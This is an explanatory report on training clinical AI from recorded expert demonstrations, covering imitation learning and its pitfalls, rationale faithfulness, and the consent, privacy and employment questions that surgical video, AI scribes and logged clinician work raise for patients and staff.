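# Learning clinical practice from expert demonstrations: consent, privacy and verification

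## What is recorded, and what a machine takes from it

Learning from demonstration is a way of building AI systems that uses recordings of people doing a task to teach a machine to do the same kind of task. Each of these recordings is called a *demonstration*. In medicine, the person recorded may be a surgeon, a pathologist moving across a magnified slide of tissue, or a clinic doctor ordering a scan.

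Machines already do some of the kinds of clinical work that such recordings show. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* (Pescio, Marzola and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that learned by imitation to do the clipping and cutting in gallbladder removal, working on organs outside the body. AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out a task step by step) can also operate the electronic patient record. *MedUIGym* (2026) is a test environment with 15,739 clinical tasks, in which agents read the record from the screen and use a mouse and keyboard, as a clinician would.

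Six steps lead from a recording to a machine that does clinical work. People give permission for the recording, and the hospital or the developers protect the identities in it. A machine learns from the recording, and people inspect what the machine has learned and correct any errors. The last step is *delegation*, which means letting the system carry out a clinical task without a person deciding each step. Early mistakes are hard to correct later, because nobody can simply remove one patient's video from a trained model.

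### Explained on purpose, or recorded in passing

An *expert walkthrough* is a demonstration that an expert makes on purpose and explains aloud or in writing. Suppose a clinic doctor starts a screen recorder, opens last year's scan report, orders this year's scan in another window, and says as she goes why the patient needs it after twelve months rather than six. The recording holds her clicks and a *rationale*, which is a stated reason for a step.

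*Observed practice* means recordings or logs of ordinary clinical work that nobody made to teach a machine. Houston Methodist Hospital films its heart and chest operating rooms, and its review board classed the filming as quality improvement, according to *Implementation of Image-Based Artificial Intelligence Is Associated with Increased Case Volume*. Nothing prompts the surgeons in that footage to explain their steps to the camera.

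Some collections fall in between. *Observer* (Johnson, Alasaly and colleagues, 2025) describes a library of filmed primary care visits at the University of Pennsylvania. The doctors saw their usual patients and added no explanations for a machine to learn from, but the team built the library for research, with AI development in mind. For *PathStream* (2026), five pathologists examined slides in a viewer that logged their movements, and gave their findings and diagnosis only at the end. These recordings were made deliberately, but they include no running account of why the pathologists looked where they did.

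Whether a recording shows a walkthrough or observed practice affects what a machine can learn and who has agreed to teach it. A walkthrough shows how the expert thinks the task should be done. Observed practice includes interruptions, shortcuts and bad days, so it shows the work more accurately but is a less reliable model to copy. It also becomes a demonstration only when somebody decides to train a machine on it, often long after the event. This is *secondary use*, the use of data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for.

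### The signals, and the people in them

Clinical recordings combine several kinds of signal, and each holds information about more people than the one doing the task.

| Signal | What it captures | Whose information it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Video (room, head camera, endoscope) | Faces, bodies, anatomy, movement, screens in view | Patient, expert, colleagues and relatives present; the hospital, through its rooms and devices |
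| Sound | Questions, instructions, narration, small talk | Everyone within range, and anyone they mention |
| Instrument motion | Where each instrument is and how it moves | Mainly the expert, whose skill it measures; indirectly the patient |
| Screen and keyboard events | Clicks, typing, open windows | Expert; the patient whose chart is open; the hospital, through its software |
| Slide-viewing logs | The region and magnification on screen at each moment | Expert; the patient, through the slide and diagnosis |
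| Record entries | Notes, orders, vital signs, who opened what and when | Patient; relatives in the family history; staff; the hospital's routines |

The Observer library collects several kinds of data from a single visit. Johnson and colleagues put a 360-degree camera in the room and offered head cameras to both doctor and patient. They added a transcript, the clinical notes, the vital signs, and a log of user actions in the patient record from 24 hours before the visit to 48 hours after it. A log that long can include staff who were never in the room. Anyone who came with the patient had to sign their own consent form. During one visit, the doctor reminded a medical student to examine patients with their shirts off, so the cameras recorded both the student and the correction.

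For clinicians, the sensitive part of a recording is often their own performance. Some hospitals have installed operating-room "black boxes" that record synchronised video, sound and physiological data. *The OR black box in urology* cites first-year data from one such programme, which showed a median of 20 errors per operation and measurable differences in skill between trainees and consultants. *Implementation of audiovisual recording in the operating room*, a French survey, notes that these systems cover the whole team, including the non-technical side of its work. Pescio and colleagues warn that visual clues in surgical video can also reveal the institution, its devices and even characteristics of the patient. This complicates *de-identification*, which means removing or masking anything that could link a recording to a person.

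A surgical robot logs the motion of its instruments as a by-product, but after hand-held keyhole surgery only the endoscope video remains, as *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) notes. In the US hospital sample it cites, three in four minimally invasive abdominal operations were hand-held. The signals that are recorded must also be synchronized. In *SAGES consensus recommendations on surgical video data use, structure, and exploration*, Eckhoff, Rosman and colleagues (2023) estimate that matching robot motion to video may require precision to the millisecond, while matching vital signs to a drug dose may need precision only to the second.

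The *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026), a collection of recorded computer use from outside medicine, omits all microphone audio from its release to protect the participants. If a hospital did the same with a narrated walkthrough, the release would leave out the expert's spoken reasons unless someone had transcribed them first.

### A file of instructions, or a set of weights

Developers can turn a demonstration into two different things. One is a *skill file*, a readable document of instructions that an AI agent follows. Products that draft these files from a screen recording are already on sale. According to OpenAI's *Record & Replay*, the file sets out when to use the workflow, what inputs it needs, which steps to follow and how to check the result. Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* advises users to talk as they record, since narration can explain why they skip a step.

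The other product is a *policy*, a trained model that maps a system's inputs to its next action. What the model has learned is stored in numerical weights, often many millions of them, and no single weight corresponds to a rule that a clinician would recognise.

| | Skill file | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Anyone who knows the task can read it line by line | Nobody can read the weights as text; people find out what the policy does by testing it |
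| Edited | Change the sentence that is wrong | Train again on better or different demonstrations, then retest |
| Copied | Copy the text; a different agent may follow it differently | Copy the weights; the behaviour comes with them, undiscovered faults included |
| Deleted | Delete the file and its copies | Delete the weights and their copies; deleting one recording leaves its influence in place until developers retrain |

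*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, similarly contrasts libraries of separate skills, which engineers can update piece by piece, with shared policies, which need less management but rely on common parameters. Correcting one behaviour of a policy may therefore disturb another. A privacy officer also cannot search a policy for a name. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) cites studies that needed specialised analysis to find features associated with memorised trajectories inside robot policies.

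The skill file comes out better in this table, but an agent has to interpret it, and that agent is a large model held in weights. Common errors in *MedUIGym* included choosing the wrong record and the wrong control on the screen. Even a perfectly written instruction to "open the patient's last report" would not prevent either error.

### Learning by imitation

Most policies learned from demonstrations come from *imitation learning*, which trains a policy to reproduce the recorded actions. The simplest form is behaviour cloning, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes in a few steps. Engineers collect expert demonstrations, which pair what the expert faced at each moment with what the expert did next. They choose a type of model and a measure of how far its action differs from the expert's. A computer then adjusts the model's weights until that difference is small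 across the examples. In a new situation, the policy produces the action that its examples make most likely.

This method needs the expert's actions as well as the scenes. When the record contains only the scenes, as with endoscope video from hand-held surgery, the learner has to infer what the expert did from how the scene changed. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, call this implicit imitation and treat it as a separate branch of the field.

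Imitation is attractive because the expert doesn't have to write the task down, and much clinical skill is hard to put into words. *An embodied cognition based model of medical experts' tacit knowledge* (Zhou, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of treating a brain aneurysm from inside the artery. The doctor must choose coils and position a catheter using a judgement of the situation that no one can fully explain. The paper quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi, "we know more than we can tell", and distinguishes knowledge that cannot be expressed from knowledge that people could state but usually don't.

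*Recapturing the History of Surgical Practice Through Simulation-based Re-enactment* finds both ideas of tacit knowledge useful for surgery, and adds that surgeons put the unsaid part into words during training. A narrated walkthrough can do the same, because the expert is addressing a learner. For skill that no one can express, recorded movement may be the best record available. Even an honest rationale therefore covers only part of what a demonstration teaches.

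### Whether the expert was right, and what the expert was looking at

A system that learns by imitation has no independent standard of good work. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe the aim as replicating the expert's behaviour, and such systems are generally not meant to find better strategies. The expert's errors go into the training data with everything else, and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis warn that the learner may repeat them, particularly in unusual cases. This is a practical worry for anyone who trains on observed practice, since one black-box programme recorded a median of 20 errors per operation. Evidence that a demonstration was correct has to come from outside it, from the patient's outcome or from another expert. *PathStream* used a sixth pathologist, who independently verified every diagnosis.

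The recording also does not show how close a decision was. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis use the example of a car at a crossroads, where the imitator receives "turn right" but not how strongly the driver favoured it. Similarly, a surgeon who nearly stopped to call a colleague can produce the same recording as one who never hesitated.

Recordings also do not identify which features of the scene mattered. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives the standard example, also from driving. A camera films the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light coincides with continued braking, so the imitator may learn to brake whenever the light is already on, an error researchers call causal confusion. The hazard on the road caused both the light and the braking, but the data alone do not ensure that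 the imitator learns this.

*CUPID* (2025) produced the effect in a real robot. The robot had to pull a book from a shelf, sideways if the book was free and vertically if another lay on top. In the demonstrations, a white background tended to appear with the sideways pull. The trained policy often followed the background, pulling sideways and bringing the upper book down. It succeeded 44% of the time. After the researchers traced which demonstrations drove the failures and rebalanced the data, success rose to 84%. They could do this because they had designed the false cue. In a hospital, the cue might be a brand of surgical drape or the layout of one clinic's software, and nobody would know to look for it. Recording more cases from the same hospital would not help much because, according to *When Listening Becomes Easier*, extra data reduce the problem only when they add the relevant variation.

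One remedy is to record what the expert attended to. *GABRIL* (2025) uses human gaze during training to steer a policy towards the features a person looked at, and pathologists' gaze is available in collections such as *PathoGaze1.0* (2025). Gaze shows where someone looked, but not how they interpreted what they saw. A rationale may also explain why they acted. A driver who says "I braked for the pedestrian" names the cause, and a supervisor can compare a clinician's stated reason with the patient's chart.

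That promise depends on *faithfulness*, the degree to which a stated rationale reflects what produced the action. An expert may leave out the cue that decided the action. If an AI system drafts the reasons for a silent recording, they are only guesses, and a trained policy could be paired with a sensible explanation while its actions still depend on the white background. A fluent reason may even make a supervisor less watchful through *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should have overruled it. The central question about learning clinical work from demonstrations is therefore whether recorded reasons actually make it safer to hand over a task or only make it seem safer.

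## What patients are asked to agree to

Hospitals often ask patients to give four different permissions with one signature: to make a recording, to keep it, to train an AI system on it, and to share it with an outside company or sell it. A patient can reasonably agree to some of these and refuse others. For example, a man having his gallbladder removed might be glad for his surgeon to review the film the following week but object to a company building a product from it.

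| Permission | What the patient needs to know | What a real choice requires |
|---|---|---|
| Make the recording | Which parts of the visit or operation; picture, sound or both | The same care without the camera |
| Keep it | For how long, where, who can open it, and whether the patient can | Deletion once the first purpose is over |
| Train an AI system on it | What the system will do, who will own it, and how hard it is to take one recording back out | Recording for care alone, with no use in training |
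| Share or sell it | Which company, in which country, with which identifiers removed, and for what payment | Recording that stays inside the hospital |

Walsh, Kearns and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical perspectives on surgical video recording for patients, surgeons and society*, reviewed 25 publications and drew up guidelines for filming operations. Patients should be told the purpose of the recording, its intended audience and which parts of the procedure it will show, and they should be free to withdraw at any stage. It should be clear from the start who owns the recording and who can access it. Withdrawal is hard to honour once a model has been trained on the recording, and patients need to be told this before they agree.

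The choice must also be voluntary. A patient who will lose the appointment by refusing has not freely agreed, however good the explanation was.

### What hospital consent forms leave out

The general form that patients sign before an operation is rarely this detailed. Habib, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Patient rights and consent form language about intraoperative audiovisual recording*, collected such forms from 104 US hospitals with high surgical volumes. Seventy contained text about recording. All 70 named the medium and 66 gave a purpose, but only 38 described any safeguard for the patient, most often de-identification. Ten mentioned the patient's rights, three mentioned withdrawing consent, one mentioned storage, and one mentioned the patient's access to the recording.

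Education was the most common purpose (54 forms), followed by research (31). Habib and colleagues do not list AI training among the purposes. A hospital that wanted to train a model on its footage would have to fit the plan under "research", "quality improvement" or "medical" purposes, and 16 forms used the word "medical" without explaining it. Only five forms dealt with contacting the patient again about an additional purpose.

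The median passage on recording was about 36 words long and written at the level of a third-year university student. The usual recommendation is a level that a twelve- to fourteen-year-old can read. Thirty-six words are too few to explain four permissions at any reading level. Some hospitals may hand out a separate form when they plan to film, and the study would have missed those. But as Habib and colleagues point out, that doesn't explain why the forms that do mention recording contain so little about safeguards and rights.

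### What a yes to recording covers

*The OR black box in urology* reports that 304 of 316 urology patients (96.2%) at a university hospital in Kiel, Germany, agreed to let the hospital store video of their operation. All 181 patients with cancer agreed. The 12 who refused were on average 13 years younger than the rest and had much less confidence in AI-assisted surgery, though 12 people are too few to support firm conclusions. The operating surgeon handed out the questionnaire during the consent talk, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have raised the figure. Although the answers were anonymous, patients may not have wanted to disappoint their surgeon.

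Evidence from Denmark is stronger in one respect, because it comes from an actual recording programme. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of an Innovative Technology Called the OR Black Box*, describe a programme at a Copenhagen hospital that involved 306 patients and reached 98% patient participation. In a French survey, *Implementation of audiovisual recording in the operating room*, 132 patients answered a more general question, and 84.8% supported introducing the technology. They were recruited through patient associations, and more than a third had suffered surgical or anaesthetic complications. Of these patients, 77.3% saw recording as a way to hold professionals to account, two-thirds worried about privacy, and 86.4% wanted a formal consent process.

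None of these figures measures agreement to commercial training. The Danish patients joined a safety programme and many of the French patients wanted accountability, and neither motive applies to a company's product. Among the Kiel patients, 84.5% wanted the data anonymised before any transfer, and 51.4% endorsed financial compensation for transferring it.

The urology paper also cites a British survey in which patients' willingness to share health data depended heavily on the recipient. *Patient Perceptions on Data Sharing and Applying Artificial Intelligence to Health Care* (Aggarwal, Farag and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 408 people at a large teaching hospital and found that 77.9% would share their data with the National Health Service (NHS), but only 26.4% with commercial companies. If the same people had answered both the Kiel question and the British one, at least roughly seven in ten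 would have agreed to storage but been unwilling to share with a company. Different people answered about different data, so this only illustrates how large the gap could be.

Support for sharing data with companies also depends on how the question is asked. *Data for sale* cites 2016 research in which 59% of UK respondents supported sharing data with companies doing health research, and 2020 research in which fewer than 25% would share anonymised data with a "for-profit company". Some of that fall may come from the wording. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* describes a workshop study of 246 patients and health professionals, in which 17% opposed giving companies access for research. When the researchers tied sharing to possible benefits, 61% preferred sharing with companies to missing out on those benefits. Many patients might therefore accept commercial training if someone explained it to them, but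 a hospital can't infer this from their consent to recording and has to ask them separately.

### AI note-taking as a test at scale

AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the doctor's note, offer the nearest large-scale evidence of what happens when recording enters ordinary care. The analogy is imperfect because the recording exists to produce a note and need not teach a machine any clinical work. The patient is also awake and can object, unlike a patient under anaesthetic. But the same four permissions arise, and often. One vendor, Abridge, supports more than 100 million clinical conversations a year, according to PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules*.

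Good practice for the first permission is simple. CTRC's *Ambient Listening AI Scribe Consent Guide For California Physicians* (2026) gives clinicians a short script for telling patients that the tool is optional and that refusing it will not affect their care. The sample chart entry records consent to audio "for documentation purposes". Consent given in response to that script does not cover training.

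Some patients have nevertheless lost their appointment after refusing a scribe. Information Age's *Patients deserve right to refuse AI scribes, watchdog warns* describes an Australian mother who declined a scribe at her child's appointment and was told she could look for another provider. A Melbourne psychiatrist likewise would not see a patient who declined. MedBound Times' *Can You Say No to Your Doctor Using an AI Scribe?* mentions a patient who had to cancel a A$1,300 appointment. In New Atlas' *AI medical scribe consent raises patient rights concerns*, the writer reports that he said no and his doctor would not hold the consultation without the tool. These are individual accounts, some perhaps of the same event, and they don't show how often patients are turned away. Digital Rights Watch's *New report finds AI scribe industry operating with no meaningful oversight* (2026) calls for a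 legal right to refuse a scribe with no effect on care.

Clinicians often cannot tell patients what happens to their recordings either. The New Atlas writer's doctor assured him that nothing was recorded, but a scribe has to capture sound to transcribe it. *Your mental health provider might be secretly tracking sessions with AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that therapists at the US health provider Kaiser Permanente said the consent process does not explain where recordings go, how long they are kept or who has access, and that managers gave them only assurances when they asked. A therapist without this information can ask permission to record, but cannot obtain informed consent to what happens to the recording afterwards.

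Several of these disputes have reached the courts. The best known concerns Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, which began using Abridge in April 2025. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) reports that the patient Jose Saucedo alleges that Sharp recorded visits without telling patients, and that the software added statements to their charts that they had consented. He says he learned from his medical notes that he had been recorded. His lawyers estimate that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. Sharp has declined to comment on the pending case, and no court has tested the allegations at trial. EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* notes that the case was still open when patients brought a similar suit against two other Californian health systems, which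 TechTarget dates to 8 April 2026. Public reports since then show no ruling or settlement in the Sharp case.

The newest complaints also concern how recordings are used. Patients of Allegheny Health Network in Pennsylvania knew that their doctors would use an AI tool. According to National Law Review's *AI in the Exam Room*, the plaintiff alleges that nobody told them their conversations would go to Abridge, or that the company could keep them for commercial purposes. National Law Review's *The Doctor Is In … and So Is the AI* reports that a mother in Ohio sued Dayton Children's Hospital on 20 November 2026, alleging that the hospital's vendor used children's visits to improve its commercial models. If the plaintiffs are right, the hospitals treated permission for the first use as permission for all four. Abridge has said that its research and development uses anonymised data obtained with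 consent. ICT&health's *Rechtszaak VS over mogelijke privacy schending AI-verslaglegging* adds that it remains unclear how much Abridge uses everyday visits to train its models.

Patients may not be able to hear the recording themselves. Gail Renee Raphael asked a court in Washington state for the audio of a telehealth visit that ended with her doctor withdrawing from her care. The judge refused on 7 August 2026, according to Henry's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, an article from the American Medical Association, which had filed a brief supporting the clinic. The judge held that the audio served an administrative purpose, like a doctor's dictation. State law exempts information that a provider compiled "solely" for such purposes. A recording that was also used to train a vendor's product might fit that exemption less well.

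### When the law requires consent

The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) lets a hospital use identifiable records without the patient's permission for treatment, payment and "health care operations", which include quality improvement and staff training. Research normally needs the patient's written authorisation, but a review board can waive this if the privacy risk is minimal and the researchers could not practicably do the study otherwise. Selling identifiable data generally needs an authorisation that discloses the payment. These limits no longer apply once the data have been de-identified to HIPAA's standard. A vendor may do the de-identifying itself if its contract allows.

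Much therefore depends on how the hospital classifies the project. Houston Methodist's board classed filming in its operating rooms as quality improvement, and a hospital that trained a model purely to improve its own surgery might argue the same. A company that wants to sell a surgical robot across the country would find that argument much harder to make.

Separately, more than a dozen states require everyone in a conversation to agree to its being recorded, which can include relatives in the room, according to the law-firm overview on Mondaq. California is one of them, and the Sharp complaint cites damages of $5,000 per violation under the state's penal code, according to ArcaMax. PYMNTS reports that Louisiana now requires a spoken disclosure before recording and Rhode Island requires notice to the patient, while HIPAA has no specific notice rule for scribes.

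These laws mainly protect conversations, so they seldom cover silent video from inside an anaesthetised patient. Courts have also not settled how far the laws apply to AI training. Eslinger's *Google Avoids Wiretap Claims Over AI Customer Service Calls* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California dismissed claims that Google broke the state's privacy law by training AI through customer-service software. Two months earlier, a judge in the same state had let eavesdropping claims proceed against the meeting recorder Otter.ai, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026). Neither case involved health care.

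The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies. One exception is the patient's explicit consent. Others cover medical care, public health, and scientific research that has a basis in EU or national law and suitable safeguards. A hospital may therefore be able to train a model on patient recordings without consent, depending on the country and the project. It must normally still inform patients, and they can often object.

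The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR and amended it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which makes clear that scientific research can be commercial. Doctors there owe patients a separate duty of confidentiality. In England and Wales, researchers who want confidential patient information without consent generally need approval under section 251 of the NHS Act 2006. England's national data opt-out lets patients keep their confidential information out of research and planning, but it does not cover anonymised data. The General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, treats consent to a keyhole or endoscopic procedure as covering the video and other images it produces, and allows doctors to use anonymised copies for other purposes without asking again.

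The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, will replace individual consent with an opt-out for much secondary use. Most of its rules on secondary use apply from March 2029. Hospitals and other data holders will have to make listed kinds of health data available to applicants who obtain a permit from a public body, for purposes that include training AI systems. The list includes data that medical devices generate automatically, which may cover some operating-room recordings. Applicants, including companies, will work with the data in a secure environment and may not use it for advertising or to set someone's insurance premium. Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, but opting out does not affect permits already granted, and member states may override an opt-out for certain public-interest purposes.

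### Two cases without individual consent

Surgeons at a hospital in Ankara routinely film free flaps, pieces of tissue that they have moved from one part of the body to another, to check that blood still flows through them. For *The Gemini Eye in Microsurgery* (2026), Aşiret, Yaşar and colleagues took 143 of these films from the hospital's archive, each of a different patient, and uploaded them to Google AI Studio, a cloud service. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, assessed each flap, and its diagnosis matched the consensus of three senior surgeons in 74.1% of cases.

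The hospital's ethics board approved the upload and waived individual consent because the films came from routine care and showed no faces, tattoos or identity bands. The hospital had no data processing agreement with Google and relied on the service's stated terms. According to Aşiret and colleagues, Google did not retain the films after each session under those terms.

The team tested a ready-made model rather than training one, so the case concerns a new use of the films and their transfer to a company. Aşiret and colleagues present the result as a baseline for a model trained on this task, which would raise the question of training with the same kind of film. They concede that hospitals need formal agreements before using the method more widely. An agreement could have set out who could keep the films or learn from them. Without one, the patients relied on anonymisation and on general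 terms they had never seen.

Foresight, by contrast, did involve training, on a national scale. The model learns from observed practice as documented in medical records, using sequences of events such as diagnoses and hospital admissions to predict what will happen to a patient next. Researchers at University College London and King's College London set out to train a version on de-identified records from about 57 million people in England, inside a secure computing environment that NHS England controls.

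Nobody asked the patients individually. The records included data from family doctors that NHS England had collected for research on Covid-19. In 2025 a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that nobody had told it this data would train an AI model, and NHS England paused the work. NHS England defended the project as Covid research and said the data had stayed de-identified and under its control. Those safeguards address the worry about leaks, but it remains unclear whether people who accepted the use of their records in a pandemic also accepted their use to train a general model of medical histories, which could later serve many other purposes.

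### The argument over waivers and opt-outs

Researchers who favour waivers worry that patients who agree will differ from those who refuse. In Kiel, none of the 12 patients who refused had cancer, but leaving them out would raise the share of cancer patients only from 57.3% to 59.5%. If only a quarter of patients agreed, as in the British answers about companies, the distortion could be serious, and the trained system might work worst for the kinds of people who refused. This argument for a waiver is therefore strongest where the most patients object, but their objections also make a waiver harder to defend.

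Rare events add to the problem. The Ankara team searched five years of films and found only 10 flaps with a failing arterial supply, when it wanted at least 30 to 50. In a group that small, each refusal removes a large share of the data. Many patients in an old archive have also moved or died, so requiring researchers to ask each of them could make the archive unusable for research. Future patients would then lose the benefit of what doctors could have learned from it, though today's patients already benefit from what doctors learned from earlier ones. The public does accept some sharing without explicit consent. In an online survey of 29,275 UK volunteers, Jones, Nelder and colleagues (2022), in *Public opinion on sharing data from health services*, found that 76% supported sharing identifiable data this way for a person's own care, though 20% were opposed even for that purpose.

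The objection to waivers is that patients allow recording in order to receive care, and a later user takes advantage of that trust for another purpose. This is most troubling when a company profits and the patient never learns of it. Patients who do find out may lose trust in all recording, including recording for safety. A waiver also doesn't guarantee a representative sample. The Ankara team needed no one's consent, but it chose films by searching for particular conditions and dropped those with poor light or identifying features. Researchers can also measure the bias that refusals cause, as the Kiel team did when it compared the age and diagnosis of patients who declined.

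An opt-out keeps most of the data and lets patients refuse, but only if they know about it. According to the University of Melbourne's *Clinicians are using AI scribes, but what happens to your medical data?*, even clinicians who use AI scribes often can't tell patients who has access to their data or what happens to it. If patients have never heard of a project, an opt-out is close to a waiver of consent. They have a real choice when the hospital tells them about the project in plain words before training starts, and when opting out takes a minute and doesn't affect their care.

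Nearly all the arguments for waivers concern archives of observed practice, where the recordings already exist and the patients are hard to reach. These arguments are much weaker for an expert walkthrough, because the clinician plans the recording and knows whose body or chart will appear in it. The hospital can therefore ask the patient about all four permissions beforehand. If the patient says no, the clinician can record the walkthrough with another patient or an invented chart.

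## What clinicians agree to when their work is recorded

Clinicians who agree to be recorded risk their reputation, and perhaps their livelihood, as well as their privacy. A surgeon, for example, may appear in hundreds of recordings, while a patient usually appears in only one. Together, the surgeon's recordings show how skilled they are, which mistakes recur and which habits have replaced the textbook method. The surgeon's employer often controls the cameras and may require staff to work under them. A machine trained on the footage may also take over part of the surgeon's job.

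### Volunteers and logged employees

A clinician who records an expert walkthrough knows what the recording is for. *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* draws on recordings of specialists examining the bowel with a flexible camera. The researchers had asked the specialists beforehand to describe their aims, their handling of the instrument and the cues they relied on. Nine of the specialists later reviewed their own footage with an interviewer. That study served human trainees, but a developer could use the same method to teach a machine. The developer could pay specialists for their time and agree with them in advance on what it would build. Anyone who disliked the terms could decline and keep working as before.

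When an employer reuses routine logs, staff have no such choice unless the employer offers one. The clearest example comes from outside medicine. In April 2026 Meta told its US employees that it would collect their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents. Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026) quotes a memo telling staff that they could help "simply by doing their daily work". Another memo, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. Profit's *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) reports that Meta promised not to use the data in performance reviews. That promise did not address some employees' fear that they were training their replacements,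 and Meta was also planning to lay off 10% of its staff.

Mathur (2026) reports in *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* that employees could not opt out of the tracking programme at first, and that more than 1,800 signed a petition against it. In June Meta let them pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes at a time. It halted the programme after an engineer found that the collected data, including private conversations, was accessible across the company. Meta says participation would be optional if the programme returned. It has not said whether it trained any models on the data. A leak of similar logs from a hospital's record system would expose patients as well as staff.

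### Whether an employee can freely agree

Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if the person can refuse without adverse consequences. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) describe this as unlikely when an employer asks staff to accept, for example, cameras in the workplace, so employers should normally rely on another legal ground. The guidelines allow an exception when refusal has no adverse consequences, and give the example of a film crew visiting an office, where employees who don't want to appear can work at equivalent desks elsewhere during filming. Similarly, if a surgeon declined to record a walkthrough, a hospital could ask a different one. But if the hospital puts permanent cameras in every operating room, a nurse who objects has no equivalent place to work.

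A hospital that does not rely on consent must show that it needs the data for another lawful purpose, such as a task in the public interest. It might easily show that it needs footage to investigate errors, but it would have a harder time showing that it needs the same footage, with staff identifiable, to help a company build a product.

Collective agreements can give employees bargaining power that they lack individually. The leading European case on their limits is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *MK v K GmbH* (2024). A German company had agreed with its works council, the elected body that represents employees, to transfer a short list of staff details to new personnel software. The council's chairman complained that the company had also transferred his pay, tax number and marital status. The court held that a collective agreement may set more specific rules but cannot relax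 the GDPR's requirement that the use of data be necessary, and that judges may fully review whether it is. A works council therefore cannot give up employees' data rights in exchange for benefits such as higher pay. According to a later summary by the Court of Justice, Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled in May 2025 that the extra transfer was unnecessary and that the chairman's loss of control over his data was itself damage.

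German works councils cannot force employers to negotiate over data protection in general, as the law firm Simmons & Simmons explains in *No Enforceable Co-Determination Right in Data Protection Law*, but they do have a say over technical equipment that monitors staff, which would probably cover operating-room cameras. The United States has no general counterpart to the GDPR, and more depends on the employer's own policy. Houston Methodist put up signs to tell operating-room staff about its recording system, but the signs gave them no choice about being recorded.

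### What staff say about recording

*Implementation of audiovisual recording in the operating room*, the French survey of patients, also covered 699 professionals, who were far less enthusiastic. More than 80% feared surveillance and control by superiors, and more than three-quarters feared that someone would use the data against them. Around 95% wanted a formal consent process for staff as well as patients. Most said they would feel mistrustful working in a room with a recorder, including 63% of anaesthesia staff. Few had ever done so, and their views might change with experience.

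Interviews at an Ottawa hospital showed a similar divide. In *Implementation of the Operating Room Black Box Research Program*, the 15 patients and 9 administrators were generally positive, while the 17 clinicians ranged from enthusiastic to threatened. The law may explain some of the unease. *Enhancing surgical performance in cardiothoracic surgery* contrasts a Danish survey, in which staff had few worries about data safety, with a Canadian one, in which staff worried more about both data safety and lawsuits.

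In *Interprofessional staff perspectives on the adoption of OR black box technology*, nurses most often raised concerns about privacy, while doctors raised concerns about psychological safety, meaning the confidence to speak up or admit a mistake without punishment. Nippak, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Operating Room Black Box (ORBB)*, surveyed all 50 nurses on one unit in Toronto. Most thought that a recorder could improve feedback, but slightly more disagreed than agreed that it would improve team communication. Only nine wrote comments. One expected the recorder to be used to punish team members, and another wrote that staff had to agree or be barred from the operating room. A colleague championing the project handed out the questionnaires at staff meetings, so some nurses may have withheld criticism.

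Anonymity matters to many clinicians too. In *Current perspectives on video and audio recording inside the surgical operating room*, Van de Graaf, Eryigit and Lange (2020) surveyed 679 Dutch surgeons, urologists, gynaecologists and trainees. More than a third objected to being recognisable on video, and more than half objected to recording because of legal liability. Blurring faces may not satisfy those who want anonymity, since surgeons can also be identified by their movements.

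### How people act on camera, and what the machine learns from it

Among the Dutch respondents, 40% of trainees and 30% of specialists expected to behave differently if they were recorded on video alone, rising to 71% and 57% if sound was recorded too. Far fewer expected to change how they operated, and three-quarters of all respondents thought this unlikely even with sound. These answers suggest that recording affects what people say more than how they operate.

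*Audio-video recording during laparoscopic surgery reduces irrelevant conversation between surgeons* (Bergström, Larsson and Stenberg, 2018), a small Swedish study, compared 20 keyhole operations filmed without sound to 21 in which the surgeons also wore microphones. Conversation unrelated to the operation took up 4.2% of operating time without microphones and 1.4% with them. The observer who timed the conversations knew which operations had microphones, which may have influenced the result.

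Clinicians' technique can also change when they are recorded. *Measuring the Observer (Hawthorne) Effect on Adenoma Detection Rates* (Taghiakbari, Coman and colleagues, 2023) reports that doctors in Montreal detected adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 39.4% of patients when a research assistant watched and filmed them, and in 28.3% when they were unobserved. The assistant's presence may have had more effect than the camera. *Digital Recording and Documentation of Endoscopic Procedures* summarises an earlier pilot study in which seven doctors examined the bowel more thoroughly when they knew they were being recorded than when they were recorded without their knowledge.

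The effect looks smaller in research more broadly. In *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research*, Herath, Kulas and colleagues (2026) pooled nine studies in which 15% of participants said a camera had changed their behaviour. Of the 28 studies in their review, 23 reported no change, and several found that people grew more comfortable over time. Most of this evidence is self-reported, and people can't reliably report changes they didn't notice.

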